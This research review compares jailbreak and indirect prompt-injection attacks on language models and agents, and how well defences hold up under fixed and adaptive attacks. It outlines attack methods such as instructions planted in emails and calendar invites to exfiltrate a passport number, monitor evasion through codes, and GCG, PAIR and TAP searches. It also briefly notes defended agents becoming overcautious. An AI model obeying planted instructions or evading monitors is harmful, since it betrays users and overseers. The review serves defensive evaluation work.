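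*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a later competition that avoids the problem of transferred attacks. Participants planted instructions in emails, code and web pages that an AI agent would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal this in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, which were shown under random names, and saw how each model responded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

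The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models were again slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.74 to 0.29, so capability might be strongly protective or mildly harmful. The relationship had the same strength and direction in both competitions. Neither included enough models to rule out chance, but that is not evidence that capability makes no difference.

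Comparisons of individual models show that similarly capable models can differ widely in robustness, even if capability contributes to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. On the attacks selected from the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed considerably in robustness despite similar capabilities. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

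Reasoning did not explain much of this variation either. In the 2025 study, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust and did almost nothing for o3-mini. In the 2026 study, Dziemian and colleagues replayed about 2,400 successful attacks on Kimi K2. The attacks worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

### Capability or targeted work

The UK AI Security Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Its main example compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts tested each for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to break the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one. Over that period, several companies added safety training and separate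 programs that monitor conversations.

Models also become more capable in six months, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. A comparison within a single model is better. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was equally capable in both cases, but the company had defended more heavily against biological misuse. That extra effort may not explain the whole gap, though. The institute notes that subjects with few legitimate uses can be easier to defend because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

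Differences between companies' models support the same conclusion. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. All four were among the most capable models of their time, so differences in general ability seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

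Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. The institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a code or language that the model understands but a weaker monitoring program does not. The monitor then misses a harmful conversation that a less capable model could not have had.

The case for capability is stronger than these comparisons suggest, however, because safety training seems to work better on more capable models. Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and longer reasoning helped McDonald and colleagues' models mainly after training had made them robust. On this view, capability does little without safety training, as the mixed results for Howe and colleagues' classifiers without adversarial training suggest, but it makes that training more effective. This view also fits the weak positive trend among released models,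 but a simpler explanation is that the companies with the best models also spend the most on defending them. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use for safety training, so outsiders cannot adjust for it.

### Trends within one developer's models

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. In the 2026 competition, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Haiku had the highest rate even though the organisers switched reasoning off for Sonnet and Opus but not for Haiku, which may have given it an advantage. However, three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and Anthropic may have trained them differently.

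Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier, but it also belonged to a newer generation. The same is true of Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison was unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks came from people attacking that model. But the set contained at most nine such attacks for each of 41 scenarios, or 369 in total. Even if all of them had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, they would explain only about 14 of the 29 percentage points between the two models. The rest is a real improvement against these attacks, from some combination of capability and training.

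Among smaller open models, the developer can matter more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but it tested only seven models, too few for the correlation to be statistically significant (p = 0.12). Jailbreaks succeeded on 30.8% of attempts against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and about 18% against two Llama models with 8 billion. Against a Mistral model with 7 billion, they succeeded on 62.0%, about twice the rate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

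The most recent comparison is evidence against steady improvement. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each a language model from a different company, rated the response harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
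|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (search using the model's replies) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP (one persuasive rewording, no feedback) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fable 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest of the three. Part of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not replying to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered prompts, TAP succeeded about equally often on both (9.7% and 10.1%) and somewhat more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Success rates differed much more between models under the persuasive rewordings, and adjusting for unanswered prompts barely changed those results. The fixed disguises rarely worked on either of the models tested with them, so a static test built from them would have made both look almost unbreakable.

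Franco also changed the attacker, using Qwen3-32B to write the attacks on the two earlier models and, some months later, the newer Qwen3.8-27B for Fable 5.1. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable attacker would raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the apparent decline in robustness came from the change of attacker.

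## Defences tested with both fixed and adaptive attacks

Tests of defences separate the effect of the attack from the effect of capability more clearly than comparisons of released models do. Researchers protect one model with extra training, a filter or a warning in the prompt, then attack it first with a fixed list of attacks and again with attacks adapted to the defence. Because the protected model is the same in both tests, a difference in capability can't be the reason if the adaptive attacks succeed far more often.

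### From image classifiers to language models

Nasr and colleagues write in their October 2025 study that defences for image classifiers kept appearing at leading conferences and then failing against simple variants of known attacks. They cite two papers that explain much of the problem. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described defences with "obfuscated gradients", where inputs that fool the model still exist but the model's loss is too erratic for a gradient search to find them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that testers must adapt their attacks to each defence.

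Adversarial training produced real robustness, at least against the kinds of attack it used, but only when it computed new attacks throughout. Training on a list of attacks prepared in advance quickly failed.

Automatic searches such as PGD need little compute and found failures in image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Automatic attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better. Many teams therefore tested their defences on old lists of jailbreaks, or ran a standard search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier.

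Their own adaptive attacks had these success rates against 12 published defences:

| How the defence works | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% and 98%, with two attacks |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
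| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the method |
| | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while using tools such as email, includes a set of fixed attacks. Their success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% against their defence.

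The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. A search for attacks that used no knowledge of this method still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. With that knowledge, the success rate rose to 95%.

For most of the other defences, it is hard to tell how much each of the adaptive attackers' advantages contributed to their success. These attackers used stronger methods, made more attempts and received feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. The results do show that the defences fail against a determined attacker.

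### Google's tests of Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same three search algorithms in both tests and changed only the system they ran the search against. In their main scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation. The attacker, who wrote the invitation, wants the model to copy the user's passport number into the event. The attacker can't see the user's conversation, so a single text has to work across many conversations. Without a defence, the best text succeeded in every test conversation.

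For the fixed test, the team tuned attacks on the undefended model and replayed them with each defence switched on. For the adaptive test, it reran the searches with each defence switched on. The table gives the highest success rate among the three algorithms. The last column gives the higher of the fixed and adaptive results, since a real attacker could use either set of attacks.

| Defence | Replayed attacks | New search | Higher of the two |
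|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that compares the reply with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Model reviews the retrieved text and its own reply | 44.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Explanation and examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Classifier that compares the reply with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% | 68.2% |
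| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Rewording of the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% | 99.8% |

The new searches did better than the old attacks against six of the eight defences and worse against the other two. The difference was clearest for the classifier that checks the retrieved text, where the old attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time and the new searches 14.8%. Based on the new searches alone, that classifier would rank third best. Shi and colleagues suspect something like obfuscated gradients, where the defence gives the search a poor signal without making the model safe.

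Ranking the eight defences by the higher of the two results gives almost the same order as ranking them by the replayed attacks alone. Only the prompt with examples of injections changes position relative to the others, dropping from fourth place to seventh. In this experiment, replaying old attacks showed fairly well which defences were better, but poorly predicted how often each would fail.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Part of this drop reflects how the attacks were selected, since Gemini 2.0 was the reference model, and the two models also differ in capability. When the team ran TAP directly on Gemini 2.5, it found an attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario and another that succeeded 53.6% of the time in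 a similar email scenario. Both rates had been close to 100% on Gemini 2.0. The training helped, especially against a search that adds random tokens. That search's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 98.6% to zero. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

### Paired tests from 2026

Several 2026 studies ran both fixed and adaptive attacks on models with public weights. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against prompt injection, most of which were also in Nasr and colleagues' study.

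Two other teams compared ways of training a model to ignore planted instructions. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) observed that a reply can answer the user's question and also obey the attacker. Meta-SecAlign learns from pairs of good and bad replies, and the GRPO method gives each reply a single score, so neither identifies which part of a mixed reply was wrong. SecOPD grades every token by giving the original model the same input without the injection, then penalising the model in training for tokens to which the original assigns a low probability.

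*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two methods that teach a model to treat an attacked prompt like a clean one. BCT trains the model to write the reply it would have given to the clean prompt, while ACT trains its internal activations to match those for the clean prompt at the point where the reply begins.

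Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested jailbreak defences that need no training. A self-reminder repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data. The layered defence combines the two and has the model review its own reply before releasing it.

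| Study | Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average across defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | None | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| | | Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
| | | GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| | | SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | None | 80.3% | 100% |
| | | ACT | 39.3% | 37.0% |
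| | | BCT | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| | | Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| | | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| | | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| | | Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| | | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| | | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The two columns often measure different things. The fixed attacks run by He and colleagues covered 420 cases, but their adaptive attacks covered only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset", so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 points instead of 20.1. Shah and colleagues average their fixed rate over four types of attack, but for their adaptive rate they count a case as broken if any of eight attempts works.

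### Errors of level and errors of ranking

A fixed test can mislead through an error of level, where every defence looks safer than it is but the order is still right, or an error of ranking, where a worse defence places ahead of a better one. Errors of level matter most to a company deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, and errors of ranking to an engineer choosing between defences.

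In Peng and colleagues' results, fixed attacks made Meta-SecAlign look much more robust than it was against an adaptive attack. The defence cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. Against PISmith, which trains a separate language model to break each target, it cut the rate only from 97.9% to 94.0%. The three defences still ranked in the same order on both tests, with SecOPD first and Meta-SecAlign last.

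The order also held on Bayoumi and colleagues' Qwen model, apart from two defences that were too close to separate in the adaptive test. Measuring how far protection shrank takes more care, because the undefended model also failed more often under adaptive attack. One way is to calculate the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defence removes:

protection = 1 − (success rate with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

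For the layered defence on Qwen, this is 1 − 9.7/34.0, or 71%, in the fixed test and 1 − 45.0/74.3, or 39%, in the adaptive one. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the fixed test overstated protection on Qwen roughly threefold. By this measure, which accounts for the undefended model's rise from 34.0 to 74.3, the overstatement is less than twofold. On Llama, the figure for the layered defence fell only from 82% to 75%, and the figure for the self-reminder did not fall.

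The fixed test also slightly misranked two defences on Llama. Fixed attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against the self-reminder, but adaptive attacks succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the self-reminder. Someone relying on the fixed results could easily have picked the weaker defence. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can argue a model out of treating a message as data, while a plain statement of the model's safety obligations gives the attacker less to argue against.

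The clearest reversal is on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks but worse against the trained attacker. The 95% intervals for the two adaptive results don't overlap (28.5% to 46.4% for ACT and 48.0% to 66.3% for BCT).

Even this reversal is uncertain, because the adaptive test probably understates how often ACT can be broken. The four fixed attack types succeeded against ACT 39.3% of the time on average, so at least one of them did at least that well. The trained attacker succeeded only 37.0% of the time, even with eight attempts per case. An attacker who combined the old attacks with the new ones would probably exceed 37.0%, and the gap between the two defences might narrow or disappear. Shah and colleagues also tested four other models on the same benchmark, and on each of them the same defence led in both tests.

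The better choice also depends on how else the defence affects the model. Under adaptive attack, each version of GPT-OSS-20B had eight attempts at each case. The BCT version completed the user's task without obeying the attacker at least once in 68.5% of cases, compared with 39.8% for the ACT version. An engineer who wants completed tasks as well as security might still prefer BCT.

Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. The 2026 results don't support this as a general rule, since SecOPD and the layered defence had the lowest attack success rates against both fixed and adaptive attacks. A low rate on fixed attacks still seems to be evidence of strength, though weak.

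### More attempts or better attacks

Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results has nothing to do with adaptation. In Bayoumi and colleagues' fixed test, the attacker had one prompt for each harmful request, while the adaptive attacker had ten attempts and could read each reply before writing the next. To separate these advantages, the team ran a third attacker that made ten attempts but learned only that each one had failed. On a sample of 100 requests to the Qwen model, the results were:

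| | Fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defence | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Letting the attacker see the model's replies added 2 successes without the defence and 7 with it, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the increase over the fixed prompts came from trying again. In all eight combinations of model and defence, the success rate of the adaptive attacker's first attempt was within 7 points of the rate for the fixed prompts. A fixed test with ten varied prompts per request might therefore have caught much of the weakness, but the study did not include one.

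Extra attempts explain less of Meta-SecAlign's failure. Peng and colleagues' fixed test already combined six kinds of attack and counted a case as broken if any of them worked. PISmith had ten attempts, not many more, but it also used an attacking model trained specifically on the defence. The same study included a simpler "basic adaptive" attack, which adjusts one standard template to the model's chat format. It succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 5.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for fixed attacks. Reporting only this result would count as an adaptive evaluation but would miss nearly all of the weakness.

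The adaptive attacks also transferred poorly. Bayoumi and colleagues sent each attack that had beaten their defended Qwen model once to Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked.

### Defences that held up

Some defences have kept the success rate of adaptive attacks low. SecOPD held PISmith's success rate to 9.0%, and the defended model averaged 88.1% on seven tests of ordinary usefulness, the same as the undefended model. ACT held a trained jailbreak attacker to a success rate of 1% or less on GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request and succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against the undefended versions. ACT was less effective on two other models, where the attacker succeeded 14% and 33% of the time.

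ACT's effectiveness also depends on the attacker's goal. On Qwen3-8B it stopped every adaptive jailbreak, but when Shah and colleagues trained ACT against prompt injection instead, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 59.3% of cases. One possible reason is that a model already has some tendency to refuse harmful requests, which ACT can extend to disguised versions. A planted instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model has to identify who gave it. In this test, the attacker only wanted the reply to begin with a particular word.

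Two of the strongest results against injections came from checking the agent's actions against the user's request. In Google's tests, the best classifier saw the request and the proposed reply but none of the retrieved text, so the attacker could not address it directly. RETA, a defence from He and colleagues, trains the agent to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task. They tried six adaptive attacks on two models, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models. This approach has an advantage over looking for suspicious text because an attacker who rewords an injection still cannot change the user's request.

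All of these results call for caution because the team that developed each defence also chose and ran the attacks on it. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as strong when their developers tested them. Human attackers might also do better. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

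Some of the low attack success rates may also depend on the scenario being simple. Shi and colleagues think their warning and classifiers are probably overfitted to attacks that need only one extra action from the agent. The warning also forbids the model to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wanted to send a passport number to a travel agent. Still, the warning worked well as an additional layer of defence. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%.

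### A claim limited to fixed attacks

Not every team accepts that a defence paper must include an adaptive test. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) limit their claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. They argue that an adaptive attacker can also query the model repeatedly and tune the attack to its behaviour, and that whether a defence withstands such an attacker is a separate question.

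Some real attackers fit this description. Someone who plants instructions on a web page for AI agents to read may never see how an agent responds, and may not know which defence it uses. But Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment suggests that hiding replies from the attacker offers little protection on its own, at least against jailbreaks. An attacker who can plant many different texts has many attempts, even without feedback.

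The limited claim suits the paper's main aim of showing that a defence can resist injections without making the agent less useful. Dhouib and colleagues found that earlier training methods could make a model reluctant to act on anything it read through a tool. In one example, a defended agent needed a verification code to change a password. It could have retrieved the code itself, as the undefended model did, but it asked the user for it instead.

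RAISED trains a copy of the model to respond to an injected document as the original responds to a clean one. Some of the training tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from a tool. On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, reduced it to 1.1%, but the resulting model completed fewer ordinary tasks when no attack was present (77.3%, compared with 83.5% for RAISED and 84.5% for the undefended model).

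The fixed test therefore supports the claim about usefulness, but it can't show which of the two defences is more secure. A rate near 1% is also little evidence of how a defence would handle stronger attacks, given how Meta-SecAlign performed in tests by Nasr and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues.

Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, running PISmith with its developers' code and settings. PISmith learns from its successful attacks, but it had none against most combinations of model and defence. They left these runs out of their results and state that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. It is still unknown whether RAISED would withstand an attacker that could learn from it. SecOPD offers some indirect encouragement, since it also trains a model towards its own behaviour on clean inputs and withstood PISmith fairly well. But its training procedure differs, and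 Peng and colleagues ran PISmith on a text benchmark, not on agents using tools.

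## What dynamic tests miss and what fixed tests are still good for

No dynamic test can try every possible attack, so its score depends on the attacker as well as the model. The same model can look safe in one dynamic test and easy to break in another.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack on one model has an independent 1% chance of working, whatever the harmful request. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63.4% for 100. Now suppose that on a second model the attack always works on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Its success rate is then 1% whether the attacker makes one attempt per request or 100.

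Real models fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the chances vary between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The middle column below uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so the average chance is again 1%, but most requests have a much lower chance and a few have a much higher one.

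| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary (Beta) | 1% of requests always break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37.3% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request would give all three models the same score. Under the Beta model, once N is large, the success rate is approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

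where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Each tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 if α is 0.1 and 0.40 if α is 0.4. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested range are less certain.

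The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but better by the 15th.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) how much a single attempt can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak added, and none succeeded on the first try. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the stricter of two judges counted a success on half of the requests.

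Extra attempts help the attacker only if they differ. If the attacker keeps sending the same prompt and the model always gives the same reply, 100 attempts are worth no more than one. As a simple check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the model gave a different response almost every time.

### The cost of an attack

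Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the computer operations that an attack requires, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 250-token reply from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 trillion operations. A single step of GCG on the same model takes about 180 trillion, because it tests 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient.

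The study ran three attacks on ten models, with up to ten attempts per request. One attack picks from eight ready-made templates. In another, called PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply. The third is GCG. For each combination, Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation spent so far. From this "risk-compute curve" they read off the computation needed to break half of the requests:

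| Model | Attack | Requests broken within ten attempts | Trillions of operations to break half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base version | Templates | 100% | 9 |
| | PAIR | 100% | 11 |
| | GCG | 100% | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 99% | 8 |
| | GCG | 99% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 94% | 23 |
| | GCG | 73% | 400 |

On the Tulu model, all three attacks have the same success rate after ten attempts, but GCG needs more than six times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half of the requests. An attacker with limited computation would start with the templates.

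Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret because, as in Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models take more compute to run. GCG uses 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen model as on the smaller one, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the extra compute needed to run it accounts for most of the increase.

The totals also include the judge's computation. On the smallest model, a reply takes about 0.25 trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8 trillion in the template attack. A real attacker could read the replies instead of running a judge. Total computation is therefore more useful for comparing the efficiency of attacks on one model than for comparing the robustness of different models.

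The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The method would also work with larger models and stronger attacks.

### Searches with nothing to learn from

Some of the strongest attacks use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts. A common method, GRPO, has the attacking model write a group of prompts and scores each one 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. It then compares each score r with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

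advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes prompts more likely if they score above their group's average. If every prompt in a group fails, all the scores equal the average, and training on that group doesn't improve the attacker. With groups of 16, about 98% of groups contain no success if each prompt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, compared with about 19% if the chance is 10%. This kind of training therefore works worst on the models that are hardest to break at the start, where a tester most needs a strong attack.

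The result can depend heavily on how the attacker is trained. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) cites earlier results for three training methods used against GPT-5-nano. On a single attempt, plain GRPO succeeded 11% of the time, RL-Hammer 86% and PISmith 95%. A tester who had tried only plain GRPO would have thought the model fairly robust.

PISmith can also fail to start learning when none of its early attacks succeed. *Climbing the Hill* reports such failures and addresses them by changing which models the attacker trains against at each stage. If a search never has a success to learn from, its 0% success rate is better treated as a missing result than as a score.

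### When the judge is wrong

A judge's false alarms build up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Suppose a model refuses every request, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. If the errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success on 63.4% of requests after 100 attempts, the same score an accurate judge would give a model that complies on 1% of attempts.

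Different judges can also give the same attack very different scores. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages, sent them to three models, and translated the replies back into English. One judge, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. Another judge, a language model following detailed scoring instructions, gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

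Much of the gap came from harmless replies. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 had translated the request back instead of answering it. But the language model was more lenient than the third judge, a trained classifier, on an attack based on fictional scenarios. The classifier found no successes, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%.

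*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Using several judges has limited benefit because they sometimes agree almost unanimously and are still wrong.

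A search that uses the judge's scores as feedback may also learn to fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of how harmful the responses were did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attacks aimed directly at a judge could substantially inflate its scores, and that a judge's resistance depended heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions.

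### Many copies of one attack

An attack success rate measures the share of cases an attacker broke, not how many different weaknesses the attacker found. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether this matters when a developer trains a model on successful attacks. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 tasks for AI agents. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

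The team then trained copies of two models on each collection. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating recorded good behaviour. The table shows how often the strongest of three new attacks broke each copy on 40 different tasks:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
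| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

In three of the four settings, the more successful attacker produced the weaker defence, so its extra successes brought no clear benefit. The evidence that they did harm is thin, because the largest gap is 19 broken tasks against 11 and the others are only one or two tasks each. The team also chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

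He et al. suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. The attackers get rewards for variety, but these depend on wording, so an attacker can earn them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To compare attacks by strategy rather than wording, the team used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, and built a list of basic strategies from the descriptions. Another model then rated how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer found more attacks, the rating for its list levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stopped improving early or fell. When He and colleagues rewarded an attacker for finding new strategies, the ratings reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. These ratings depend on the judgement of language models, but they support the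 view that the collections contained many near-copies.

### Comparing models that faced different attacks

A dynamic test gives each model its own attacks, so a difference in scores may come from the attacks instead of the models. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. These are the success rates after ten attempts:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
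|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The extra training helped against PAIR, made little difference against the templates and apparently made the model easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strange strings of tokens. A study that used only one of these attacks could find either model more robust, depending on the attack. Even with PAIR alone, the ranking depends on the computing budget, because the original model was harder to break than the retrained one with a small budget but easier with a larger one.

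The rules of the search can also change which attack does better. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that rewrites the request led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced how many separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

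Using the same attacker and budget for every model removes some of these differences, but the attacker's ability relative to each target still affects the score. Researchers may also use "adaptive" differently, some for an attacker that knows how the defence works and others for one that learns from the model's replies.

### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test avoids many of these problems because every model gets the same inputs. It also needs far fewer attempts. The dynamic attacks in He et al. allowed about 250 attempts per task, or roughly 10,000 for 40 tasks, while a fixed test with one prepared attack per task needs 40.

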